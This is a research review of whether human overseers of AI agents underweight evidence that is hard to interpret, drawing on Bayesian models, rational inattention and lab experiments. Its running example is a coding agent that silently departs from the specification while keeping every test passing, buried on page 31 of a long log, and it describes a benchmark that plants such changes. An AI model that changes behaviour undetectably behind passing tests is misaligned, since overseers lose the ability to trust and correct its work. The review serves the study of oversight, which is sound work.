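# Do human overseers underweight evidence that is costly to interpret?

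## What it means to underweight evidence that is hard to interpret

Overseers are people who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide whether to accept, reject or correct their output. They usually have cues, which are signs of quality they can read at a glance, such as a passing test or a confident tone. Often they can also get evidence that takes work to understand, such as a long log, a proof or a source document. An overseer underweights a piece of evidence if it changes their belief by less than Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, requires. Psychologists, accounting scholars, software engineers and AI safety researchers have gathered data that bear on whether people underweight evidence that is hard to understand, and on whether they do so by mistake or because checking isn't worth the effort.

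Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own, for a program that marks short quiz answers. Under the specification, an answer earns a point only if it matches the key exactly. The agent delivers a program that passes every test, along with a 40-page log of its actions. A line on page 31 shows that the agent ran into trouble with punctuation and switched to accepting any answer with a similar meaning, a change that none of the tests checks for. The engineer can read the test result in a second, but might need an hour to find that line and see that the program now awards marks on a different basis.

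The case is invented, but its details are ordinary. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted five changes of this sort in each of 100 software projects, and each change had to leave the existing tests passing. One of their examples replaces exact matching with matching by similarity of meaning. They also collected logs from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. These averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 40,000 words, so a 40-page log would be fairly short.

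### Who oversees, and what they run short of

The engineer reviews an agent's work before using it, and many organisations depend on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

Other overseers work earlier, while a model is still in training. Raters compare or grade its outputs, and developers use those judgements to train it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the worry that raters' systematic errors will enter the training signal along with their good judgements. AISI also expects to need human auditors for AI systems that do long stretches of autonomous work. Automated filters would flag suspicious activity, and a person would confirm the suspicion before anyone took a costly step.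 The auditor may never have seen the code before, and nearly everything they review may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare item that is not.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper led by AISI researchers, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgements that shift with the context, values that differ and conflict, limited attention and capacity for work, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited ability to verify work that calls for more expertise than people have. Attention is a bottleneck because AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor, and expertise is one because they increasingly work on problems that people cannot judge unaided. The engineer may have no spare hour for the log, or may read page 31 and lack the background to see why the line matters. Voudouris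 and colleagues point out that these systems solve expert-level problems and then fail in unintuitive ways, so past performance is a poor substitute for checking. Much research on scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge alone, aims to turn hard judgements into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge.

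### Weight in the odds form of Bayes' rule

Judging that someone gave a log line too little weight requires a number for the right weight, which Bayes' rule gives. In its odds form, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence is diagnostic if its ratio is far from 1.

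Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) give a medical example. A disease affects 2% of a population, and a test comes back positive for 96% of people who have it and 8% of those who don't. A positive result is therefore twelve times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. The prior odds of 2 to 98 become 24 to 98, a probability of about 20%. Many people would guess far higher, but a modest belief can be the correct response even to strong evidence.

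Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and leaves room for a weight, *w*, on each piece of evidence:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ (*w* × log likelihood ratio)

A weight of 1 is correct, a weight below 1 is underweighting, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as not having the evidence. The plain sum assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. That assumption would have failed if, for example, the engineer had learned from the log that the agent rewrote the tests, because the engineer would then have had to reconsider the green result as well.

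In the quiz program example, suppose that one in ten of the agent's programs has a serious flaw, so the prior odds of a flaw are 1 to 9. A flawed program passes the tests half as often as a sound one, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The line on page 31 is twenty times as likely to appear in a flawed program's log as in a sound one's, but it isn't proof, because the agent could have restored exact matching later. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 1/2 × 20, or 10 to 9, and the probability of a flaw is 53%. In natural logarithms, the posterior odds are −2.20 − 0.69 + 3.00 = 0.11.

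If the engineer gives the log line a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.50 instead of 3.00, and the probability comes out at 20%. If the engineer ignores the log, the probability is 5%. Someone who holds back any program with at least a 30% chance of a serious flaw would ship this one in both cases, but would stop it if the log line were given full weight.

The result also depends on how the engineer reads the easy cue. The existing tests pass whether or not the flaws that Sun and colleagues planted are present, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about them. With that ratio, the correct probability in the example rises to 69%. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some instead used test results as guarantees that code was correct. Taken literally, a guarantee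 has a likelihood ratio of zero, which reduces the odds of a flaw to zero, and no log line can then raise them.

### Awareness, acquisition and integration

Accounting researchers have spent decades studying a similar problem, that investors don't fully use company reports anyone can download. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, divide the work of using a report into steps, each with its own cost. Awareness costs come from learning that a piece of information exists, for instance by skimming an annual report for a certain footnote. Acquisition costs come from obtaining the information and extracting it in usable form. Integration costs come from working out what it implies for the firm's value. Blankespoor and deHaan (2025), in *Information processing costs*, describe the steps in everyday terms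 as deciding what information you want, gathering it, and interpreting it for the decision at hand.

For the engineer, awareness means knowing that the log might contain something about how the program marks answers. Acquisition means opening the log and getting to page 31. Integration means connecting the line to the specification and concluding that the marks are now wrong. The interpretation cost is the time and effort this last step takes to turn available evidence into a conclusion.

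Blankespoor and colleagues concede that the division is a simplification and that the lines between the costs can blur. It is still useful because a remedy for one cost may leave another unchanged. Making reports easier to find lowers awareness and acquisition costs but does little for integration costs. A link from an AI answer to its source, or a search box on a log, should have the same limitation. Unlike the other steps, integration is largely a matter of degree, since an investor can nearly always improve an estimate slightly by thinking a little longer. Every step also has an opportunity cost, because time spent on one report can't be spent on others, and an engineer with six agents running faces the same trade-off.

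Some direct evidence shows that monitors can get better at finding relevant information without getting better at interpreting it, though the monitors tested were AI models. Sun and colleagues reorganised software projects into a map of linked behaviours and asked models to spot planted changes. With the map, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. These results give little indication of how large the gap would be in people.

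### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the engineer ships the quiz program. They may never have examined the log, or they may have read the line and mistaken the switch for a routine fix. They may also have understood that such a line is a strong warning and still raised their estimate of the chance of a flaw too little. Only this last case is underweighting in the strict sense. An engineer who has not opened the log and puts the chance of a flaw at 5% is applying Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence they have, and any fault lies in the decision not to look. An engineer who misreads the line may also apply the rule correctly, but with the wrong likelihood ratio.

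The arithmetic shows how easily an observer could confuse them.

| What the engineer does with the log line | Likelihood ratio used | Weight | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never examines it | none | 0 | 5% |
| Reads it as routine | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Reads it as a mild warning | 4.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Understands it, underweights it | 20 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Understands it, weights it fully | 20 | 1 | 53% |

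A final judgement of 20% fits a misreading of the log as well as it fits underweighting. The engineer could also have given the log full weight and counted the green test about three times. Group averages can also mislead. If half of a group never opens the log and the other half uses it perfectly, the average probability is 29%. An analyst who fitted a single weight to that average would get about two thirds and might report mild underweighting, although nobody in the group underweighted anything.

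Many findings about oversight don't establish whether people underweighted the evidence. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when checking an agent's trace, the record of steps and reasoning that it shows its user. The misses alone don't show whether participants skipped the relevant step, misunderstood it or gave it too little weight. Skipping is plausible. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists stopping a search at the first option that seems good enough among the known distortions of human judgement, and a passing test makes it easy to stop checking.

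A researcher needs more than the verdict to tell these failures apart. Records of what people opened, and for how long, can identify evidence they never examined. Asking them what the evidence means, or how much more likely it would be if there were a flaw than if there were not, can expose a misreading. Someone who states the right ratio but reports a belief that does not follow from it has underweighted the evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer explanation of page 31 does not help an engineer who never reads that far.

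### An error by which standard?

Whether the engineer is wrong to neglect the log depends on the standard used. If the standard is accuracy, the engineer should reach the belief that correct use of all the available evidence would support, here 53%, and anyone who ends up at 5% has fallen short. Another standard is accuracy net of effort, under which neglecting the log is a mistake only if the better decision would have been worth the effort of reading and thinking.

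Suppose that reading the log takes an hour and would settle the question, and that a flaw found at that stage takes no extra time to repair. After the green test, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 19. If a missed flaw would take ten hours to repair, reading the log saves about half an hour of repairs on average, so the engineer does better to leave it unread. If the repair would take a hundred hours, reading saves more than five on average, and leaving the log unread is an error by both standards. The break-even point is a repair of nineteen hours. Economists use the term "rational inattention" for leaving evidence unread because the expected benefit is smaller than the effort of reading it.

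Overseers seem to think in these terms. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed opted for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 human raters for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recommend evaluating aids for overseers on accuracy and time together, partly because large increases in completion time did not consistently make the raters more accurate.

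The choice of standard matters most for evidence that nobody examined. Net accuracy can also excuse some misreading, since a quick skim may be sensible for a low-stakes task. It is a much weaker excuse for underweighting evidence already understood, because the engineer has already spent an hour on the log and giving the line its full weight takes almost no more effort. Net accuracy also requires a decision about whose effort and losses to count. A rater who earns the same fee with or without opening a cited source loses nothing by skipping it, but the people who later use the model may be worse off.

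Both standards need a right answer to measure against. AISI's agenda assumes there is one, since it treats the quality of an output as knowable in principle even if nobody can see it immediately. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues focus on "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such a task no one can say with confidence that a line in a log should get a ratio of 20 rather than 2, so no one can measure *w*. Researchers who want to measure it have to use tasks whose answers they already know, and overseers may behave differently on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

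## What models of limited attention predict

Whether the engineer was wrong to leave the log unread depends partly on how useful reading it would have been. Economists have three kinds of model of people who face more information than they can absorb, and each gives a different reason why hard-to-interpret evidence might have little effect. In rational inattention, people skip the evidence because reading it would take more effort than it is worth. In noisy processing, they read it but understand it imprecisely, so they are cautious about their conclusions. In models of mistaken attention, they overlook the evidence or misjudge its value.

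### When reading pays

Suppose that 10% of an AI's outputs are flawed, and that accepting a flawed output loses 100 points while rejecting a sound one loses 20. An overseer who doesn't read the log does best to accept everything, which loses 10 points per output on average, compared with 18 for rejecting everything. Reading the log catches 90% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm, so it cuts the average loss to 1 point. Reading is therefore worthwhile if the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of less than 9 points per output.

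The general rule is to read the evidence if doing so would reduce the expected loss from the best decision by more than the interpretation cost. Evidence that couldn't change the decision has no value by this rule, however diagnostic it is. In the example, the value of reading is 90 times the probability of a flaw while that probability is below one in six. The value peaks at 15 when the probability reaches one in six, because accepting and rejecting then have the same expected loss. It falls to zero at two in three, above which the overseer would reject the work even after finding nothing wrong in the log.

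The economist Christopher Sims developed this trade-off into the theory of rational inattention in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the work that followed, put its premise briefly: "Available information is not internalized information." People in the theory choose what to attend to and how closely, knowing that attention has a price. Then they update by Bayes' rule on whatever they took in, and act. The price is usually proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so an overseer can look more or less hard instead of reading everything or nothing. The best policy then has this form:

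P(accept | state) = P(accept) × e^(U(accept, state)/λ) ÷ [P(accept) × e^(U(accept, state)/λ) + P(reject) × e^(U(reject, state)/λ)]

The state is "flawed" or "sound", U is the payoff, λ is the amount of payoff the overseer gives up for each unit of information, and P(accept) and P(reject) are the overall shares of outputs that the overseer accepts and rejects. With the losses above, the formula implies that the overseer accepts 4% of flawed outputs if λ is 20 and 41% if λ is 50. If λ is above about 108, the overseer stops looking and accepts everything. Doubling both losses has the same effect as halving λ. In the theory, an overseer who accepts 41% of flawed outputs has still made correct use of all the information they took in, though they may look careless.

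A simpler model, in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), treats checking as a search in which a flaw, if there is one, turns up after a random time that averages *t* minutes. Let *q* be the share of drafts with a flaw, *c* the minutes lost later if a flaw is missed, and *r* the minutes needed to repair one that the checker finds. The best checking time is *t* × ln(*q*/*q₀*), where *q₀* = *t*/(*c* − *r*), or zero if *q* is below *q₀*. With an average search of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and 10 hours lost to a missed flaw, *q₀* is about 0.85%. If 10% of an AI system's drafts have a flaw, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft.

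An odd consequence is that someone who checks optimally lets flaws through at the rate *q₀*, whatever the system's error rate, until the system is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, improving the system shortens reviews but doesn't lower the rate at which flaws get through. The exact result depends on the assumed search process, and Lijo finds that it holds only approximately under some others. Still, shorter reviews of a more reliable system don't prove neglect.

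Easy cues complicate the decision because overseers usually see them first. Suppose the worked example also includes tests that catch three quarters of the flaws and never fail sound work, and that reading the log costs 3. Without the tests, the overseer reads every log and loses 1 per output to missed flaws. With them, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 2.7%. Reading the log would then save only 2.4, so the overseer skips it. More flawed work gets through, and the loss from missed flaws rises to 2.5 per output, even though the overseer has interpreted the tests correctly. The overseer is still better off, because losses and reading costs together fall from 4 to 2.5.

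Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse the same interaction with AI advice in place of the tests. They prove that if only two states matter, such as flawed and sound, advice never lowers the average quality of an optimal reader's decisions. The proof assumes that the reader can acquire any amount of information, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. A log with a fixed cost of 3 doesn't fit that assumption, which is why the tests could do harm. With three states, advice can do harm even under their assumption, because it can make people confident enough to stop a worthwhile investigation. With four, it can also draw attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes.

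### Evidence that people understand imprecisely

An overseer who reads the log may still have only a rough idea of what it implies. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, model this as noise in the step from a fact to its consequences, which is close to what accounting researchers call integration. In their model, a person's estimate of how much a fact should matter is:

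estimate = *m* × true implication + (1 − *m*) × default + noise

The precision *m* runs from 0 to 1. The default is what the person would assume without thinking, and for a line in a log, a natural default is that the line changes nothing.

In the quiz program example, the line on page 31 should add 3.00 to the log odds of a flaw. If the engineer's precision is 0.5, their estimates of that figure scatter around 1.50, and a typical engineer ends up putting the probability of a flaw at 20% instead of 53%. An engineer who understood the line perfectly but gave it a weight of 0.5 would also end up at 20%. But part of what seems alarming in a hard log may come from a misunderstanding, and an engineer who knows this should stay closer to what they believed before. Such an engineer underweights the line compared with a reader who understood it perfectly, but their belief is correct given what they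 did understand.

Precision depends on effort relative to complexity, which grows with the number of parts that matter. In the basic version of the model, precision equals (effort/complexity) raised to a power between 0 and 1. A problem that requires combining five equally important log entries is five times as complex as one that a single entry settles. Gabaix and Graeber use a power of ¼ in one illustration, which means that just enough effort to understand the single entry fully would give a precision of 0.67 on the five. Higher stakes raise precision by making more effort worthwhile.

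Gabaix and Graeber tested the model on 194 people who divided food delivery vouchers between two dates under varying budgets and interest rates. Predicted complexity explained 79% of the variation in how complex people found the tasks, but only about 28% of the variation in average errors and 9% of the variation in decision time. People also responded less to the numbers in tasks that the model predicted would be more complex. This is decent evidence that people respond less when problems are harder, but dividing vouchers is very different from judging whether a program is sound. The model also leaves out flawed intuitions and beliefs that people hold because they want them to be true, both of which could affect an overseer who wants to finish.

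### Mistaken beliefs about what is worth reading

In the worked example, suppose again that reading the log costs 3 and that no tests screen the work. Reading saves 9, so the overseer should read. But an overseer who believes that only 2% of outputs are flawed expects to lose 2 without reading and 0.2 with it. The apparent saving of 1.8 is less than the cost of 3, so they skip the log. They correctly apply the rule for when to read, but their false belief about the flaw rate leads to an avoidable loss of 6 per output.

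An easy cue could produce such a belief. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that the work is flawed and assumes that sound work is more than five times as likely as flawed work to pass a test. After seeing a pass, they would lower that probability to about 2%. If the flaws are like those that Sun and colleagues planted, which left every test passing, the probability should stay at 10%.

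In Lijo's model, a checker loses more time by underestimating the error rate in drafts than by overestimating it. A checker who underestimates the rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of missed flaws are included. This assumes an error rate high enough that even the overconfident checker does some checking. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment, with an AI reviewer instead of people. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

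An overseer may never discover such a mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) show why in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*. People in their model attend only to data they consider relevant, and they often consider the data that would correct them irrelevant. In one example, a patient is sure that she rarely gets over a cold quickly without a certain medicine. She tracks her recovery only when she takes it, so she never learns that it makes no difference. An overseer who never opens the logs of accepted work likewise misses the evidence that would correct the mistake.

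Large errors can last longer than small ones. If reading the logs takes effort worth 3 units, an overseer who puts the rate of flaws at 5% expects reading to save 4.5 units, so they read the logs and soon find more flaws than expected. An overseer who puts the rate at 2% never looks. Reading seems worthwhile only if the estimate is above 3.3%. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues attribute these errors more to people seeing no benefit in attention than to the effort it takes, so evidence can go unread even if it is easy to read. They cite Indonesian seaweed farmers who ignored the size of the pods they planted, although they could have learned from their own harvests that it mattered. Delegating the reading to other people or to algorithms can entrench the mistake, because the overseer gets answers only to the questions that someone thought to ask.

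Direct tests of whether people judge the value of attention correctly are rare. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offering 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a survey days or weeks later. With a bonus of $3 or $4, reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points, so each extra dollar of bonus should have made a reminder worth about 29 cents more to the workers. But the amount they would pay for reminders rose by only 7 cents per extra dollar. Across all conditions, the workers underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

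In another of their experiments, participants judged whether an image contained more correct or incorrect sums. Cutting the number of sums from 100 to 10 raised accuracy by 19 points, yet an extra dollar of reward raised what people would pay for the shorter version by only 10 cents. After a round of practice, the increase was 3 cents. This drop came mainly from people whose feedback happened to show that they had done at least as well on the long version. The results of a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni were similar but too imprecise to rule out correct valuation.

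None of these tasks involved overseeing AI, and the experiments measured demand for help with attention, not neglect of evidence. Still, people responded to stakes in the right direction but too weakly, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they know how valuable their attention is. The results also give a reason to doubt that overseers would seek out a tool that made logs easier to read, even if it worked.

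### Counting shared evidence twice

An overseer can also misjudge the value of a cue by treating it as new when it repeats something they already know. The engineer might see the green test and then read in the agent's summary that the tests passed. If they count both, they give the pass a likelihood ratio of 1/4 instead of 1/2 and estimate the probability of a flaw at 36% instead of 53%, even though they give the log line its full weight.

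Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double-counting shared evidence does harm. In their model, a worker and an AI system hold partly overlapping evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the worker adds up the two sets. A worker who allows for the overlap does at least as well as either would alone. A worker who ignores it can do worse with the AI system's help than without it, if the overlap is large and the system's evidence is weak. With 90% overlap and full trust in the system, this happens whenever the system's evidence is less than 80% as informative as the worker's own.

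The researchers then fitted the model to data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI system's help. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The overlap was small, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. The larger problem was that people gave the AI system's information only 0.285 of the weight it should have had under Bayes' rule. However, the researchers measured that information by how often the system answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, a figure the participants never saw. Some of the shortfall may therefore have arisen because people reasonably discounted answers whose reliability they didn't know. Noisy processing would produce the same pattern.

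### When the loss falls on someone else

The strongest defence of overseers is that skipping costly evidence is sensible for someone weighing their own effort against their own losses. This defence can fail when customers, colleagues or the public bear part of the loss. In the worked example, with its reading cost of 3, suppose the overseer correctly believes that 10% of outputs are flawed but bears only a fifth of the loss from accepting flawed work. They expect reading to save them 10% × 90% × 20, or 1.8, the same as the overseer who believed in a 2% rate, so both skip the log. Better information about flaws would lead the mistaken overseer to read it, but would not change the other's decision, because that overseer has made no mistake about their own interests.

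In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. Checking harder catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes any task in which they find one. The worker chooses whatever suits them best, but the institution that employs them gets the outcome. Because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, they delegate all of it or none. A slightly slower worker may therefore accept all the AI's output unchecked, while a slightly faster one does everything by hand.

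In the model's default example, success instead of failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. For a worker of middling speed whose checking skill is 0.1 on the model's scale, the first small amount of checking returns 0.56 per unit of effort. The worker counts that unit as 1 and so does no checking. The same checking would return 1.31 to the institution, which counts the effort as only 0.3. Although workers in the basic model have accurate beliefs, some deliver less value to the institution than they did before AI, and a more capable AI system can increase their number. Overestimating the system makes the problem worse. More workers check when the institution pays for checking it can observe.

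Losses to others don't always mean there is too little checking, though. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firm owners who pay for verification that keeps AI agents from chasing a score instead of doing useful work. If firms share no common risk, owners can buy too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make society better off. With a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. A researcher therefore has to say who loses and how much before calling skipped evidence a social mistake.

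### Observations that would separate the explanations

Three changes to an overseer's situation help to distinguish these explanations: raising the stakes, providing an accurate translation of the evidence into plain terms, and giving feedback about how often accepted work turns out to be flawed.

| Explanation | Higher stakes for the overseer | Free translation of the evidence | Feedback on flaws |
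|---|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | More reading | Neglect disappears | No lasting change |
| Noisy processing | More effort and a stronger response | Belief moves by the full amount | Little change unless understanding improves |
| Mistaken attention | Too weak a response, or none | Helps only if the overseer looks at it and sees its value | More reading, if the feedback covers the neglected flaws |
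| Loss falls on others | More reading | Neglect disappears | No lasting change |

Raising the stakes is the least conclusive test. If both losses doubled, an overseer who believes the flaw rate is 2% would expect reading the log to save 3.6 and would start reading it, just as a well-informed overseer might. Only someone who had ruled out flaws altogether would ignore the log at any stakes. For an overseer who bears a small part of the loss, the test has to raise their own stakes, since a larger loss to customers alone would not change their behavior. Asking overseers how often they think the work is flawed and comparing their answers with the true rate is more informative than raising the stakes.

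Feedback can correct a false belief only if it reaches the person who holds it. The overseer who expects one flaw in 50 accepted outputs would face about five, which is hard to overlook. But if the flaws go unnoticed, or lead to complaints to another department, the overseer learns nothing from them. It takes far longer to establish that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an overseer would have to check 352 drafts without finding a flaw to conclude this with 95% confidence.

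Giving overseers a ready-made translation of the evidence comes closest to isolating underweighting in the strict sense. The translation removes the effort of interpretation and most of the noise, so rational inattention and noisy processing both predict that overseers will then update as much as Bayes' rule requires. If an overseer who has the translation states the right likelihood ratio but still updates too little, neither the effort of reading nor imprecise understanding can explain the shortfall.

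## Laboratory experiments with easy and hard signals

Researchers can measure underweighting directly in a laboratory because they can choose problems for which they know the correct belief. The standard design uses two bags of coloured balls. One holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and the other holds 30 red and 70 blue. A computer picks a bag at random, draws a ball from it and shows the ball to a participant, who states how likely each bag is. If the ball is red, Bayes' rule gives a 70% probability that it came from the mostly red bag, so a participant who says 60% has underreacted and one who says 80% has overreacted.

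Participants in such experiments usually underreact, but most of the experiments used only two bags. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, gave 3,856 online participants between two and eleven bags. Adding bags makes it harder to work out what a red ball implies, though the ball is just as easy to see. Each participant did 8 to 15 tasks and could earn $10 for a belief within 3% of the correct one.

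With two bags, people underreacted on average, but with three bags most participants overreacted, and overreaction was greatest with eleven. At first sight, this counts against the idea that people underweight evidence that is hard to interpret.

### Attention first, then imprecise processing

Ba and colleagues explain the reversal with a model that has an attention stage and a processing stage. People can't keep many bags in mind at once, so in the attention stage they concentrate on the one that the ball is most typical of. For a red ball, that is the bag with the most red balls. They then act as if the probability of drawing the ball from each bag were:

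distorted probability = true probability × (true probability ÷ overall probability of that colour)^θ

If θ is zero, there is no distortion. Otherwise the effect is the same as counting the ball 1 + θ times, which means giving it a weight *w* above 1. In the processing stage, people apply Bayes' rule to this distorted picture, but imprecisely, so their answers drift towards an even split between the bags:

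stated belief = λ × belief from the attention stage + (1 − λ) × (1 ÷ number of bags)

Here λ equals 1 for someone who processes the information perfectly. It has a similar role to the precision *m* in Gabaix and Graeber's model.

Ba and colleagues estimated θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70. Suppose that a participant sees a red ball and that the reddest bag holds 90 red balls out of 100. If the only other bag holds 10 red balls, the correct belief in the reddest bag is 90%. At the estimated values, the attention stage raises this belief to 98% and the processing stage lowers it to 84%, so the participant underreacts. With three more bags, holding 30, 50 and 70 red balls, the correct belief is 36%. The attention stage raises it to 47% and the processing stage lowers it only to 39%, so the participant overreacts. The attention stage distorts the belief more when there are more bags because more of the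 probability lies on bags that the participant neglects.

These estimates are fitted across many tasks, so they don't match every task well. For two bags with 70 and 30 red balls, they imply a belief of 73% instead of the correct 70%, which is a slight overreaction, yet participants underreacted in nearly all the two-bag tasks. The model still needs both stages to account for the results. In tasks with more than two bags, the full model captured 92% of the predictable variation in beliefs that Bayes' rule missed, compared with 36% for the processing stage alone and almost none for the attention stage alone. Among the 1,546 participants with enough data for individual estimates, 70% showed both distortions and 16% showed neither.

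Participants' beliefs moved less, relative to the correct movement, when the evidence was stronger. In Ba and colleagues' experiment with five bags, the excess movement as a share of the correct movement fell by 0.56 as the proportion of red balls in the reddest bag rose from 60% to 90%. When one of two bags was more likely from the start and the ball supported it, participants moved their belief in the wrong direction nearly 30% of the time. In the model, this happens because a pull towards an even split can outweigh a weak confirming signal.

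### Why complexity pushed beliefs both ways

To test the attention stage, Ba and colleagues made participants click on a bag before entering a belief about it. In these five-bag tasks, participants' first click was three times as likely to be on the bag that the ball was most typical of as on the next most popular choice. Clicking used up some attention, and overreaction grew. The estimate of θ rose from 0.99 to 1.26, while λ barely changed.

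In another version, participants saw the ball first and then had to click on each bag to learn what it contained. Anyone who clicked on all five had the same information as before, but they couldn't tell in advance which bag the ball was evidence for. Their first clicks were spread evenly across the bags, and they overestimated the probability of whichever bag they opened first. In every five-bag task, participants went from overreacting on average to underreacting.

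A follow-up by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025), *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, compared simple and complex tasks without any cue to direct attention. People underreacted in both, but more in the complex tasks. Greater complexity made their processing less precise, and there was no attention cue to counteract the resulting underreaction.

The 2024 and 2025 results are therefore compatible. Complexity on its own weakens the response to evidence, but if the evidence also brings one possibility vividly to mind, people may concentrate on that possibility and overreact. Whether they underreact or overreact also depends on which possibility stands out. In a version with balls of three colours, beliefs moved 30% too little when the ball was most typical of the middle bag, and 38% too much when it was most typical of a bag at either end.

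Ordinary highlighting was less effective than this kind of cue. Ba and colleagues marked one bag in bright yellow, or paid participants only for their belief about one bag. Both methods drew attention to that bag while the bags' contents were hidden. Once participants could see the contents, they mostly attended to the bag that matched the ball, even if another bag was highlighted or determined their pay.

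For the quiz program described earlier, this suggests that the wording of the log affects how an engineer reacts. A line saying that the agent had disabled a security check would immediately bring a serious flaw to mind, and the engineer might overreact. The line on page 31 brings no particular failure to mind, so the engineer is more likely to underreact.

Whether people underreact or overreact can also depend on the question they have to answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, showed participants a firm's stock price growth. People underreacted when they judged whether the firm was good or bad, but overreacted when they predicted its future growth from the same information. Fan and colleagues think people simplify the two problems differently. Ba and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a forecast usually involves more possible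 outcomes. In their work, most people overreacted when asked for the probabilities of 11 possible prices, but most underreacted when the same prices were grouped into two ranges.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose that people start with an expectation from experience of how informative a signal is, then adjust it too little. If they neglect one feature that determines a signal's strength, they underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones. If they neglect several, this pattern can fail. *Huge If True* (2026) similarly predicts that when people are less certain how much a surprise should matter, their response is steeper for small surprises and flatter for large ones. On either account, people would tend to underweight a log line with a likelihood ratio of 20, and might give a mild warning more weight than it deserves.

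Unlike these designs, a belief-updating experiment in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention* (Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner, 2026) directly varied the cost of reading. Higher information costs made participants less responsive to signals. Rational inattention also predicts this, so the weaker response alone doesn't show that participants made a mistake.

### Acting as if one explanation were certain

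People sometimes know they are uncertain but act as if they were certain. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked participants to estimate the values of eight fictitious companies. One of two formulas gave the correct values, but participants didn't know which. One formula used the chief executive's competence and the number of supporting staff, and the other used the number of products and the cost of research. Participants got a clue about which formula was correct, and the clue was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw each formula's answer, while others had to calculate the answers themselves.

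Suppose the formula favoured by the clue gives 80 and the other gives 40. The best estimate is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40, or 66. People who had to do the calculations tended to answer as if the favoured formula were certainly right, which here means 80. They took 49 seconds per company and spent more of their time looking at the favoured formula. People who were shown the formulas' results took 17 seconds and took more account of both formulas. Showing them the results is close to the free translation of evidence discussed in the previous section.

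When Musolff and Zimmermann asked how likely each formula was to be correct, participants' answers still reflected the uncertainty. The gap between what they believed and how they acted persisted when the researchers asked a day later. In a separate experiment, people settled on one formula even when both were equally likely to be correct.

Saving effort could explain much of this. Under the payment rule, answering 80 instead of 66 lowered the chance of a $10 bonus by about two percentage points. Only one participant in ten could win a bonus, and it depended on a single decision picked at random. The expected loss was therefore well under a cent per company, so participants had little financial reason to do the second calculation. But saving effort doesn't explain why people with the harder task were more confident that their estimates were close to the best possible ones, even when they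 had to bet on it.

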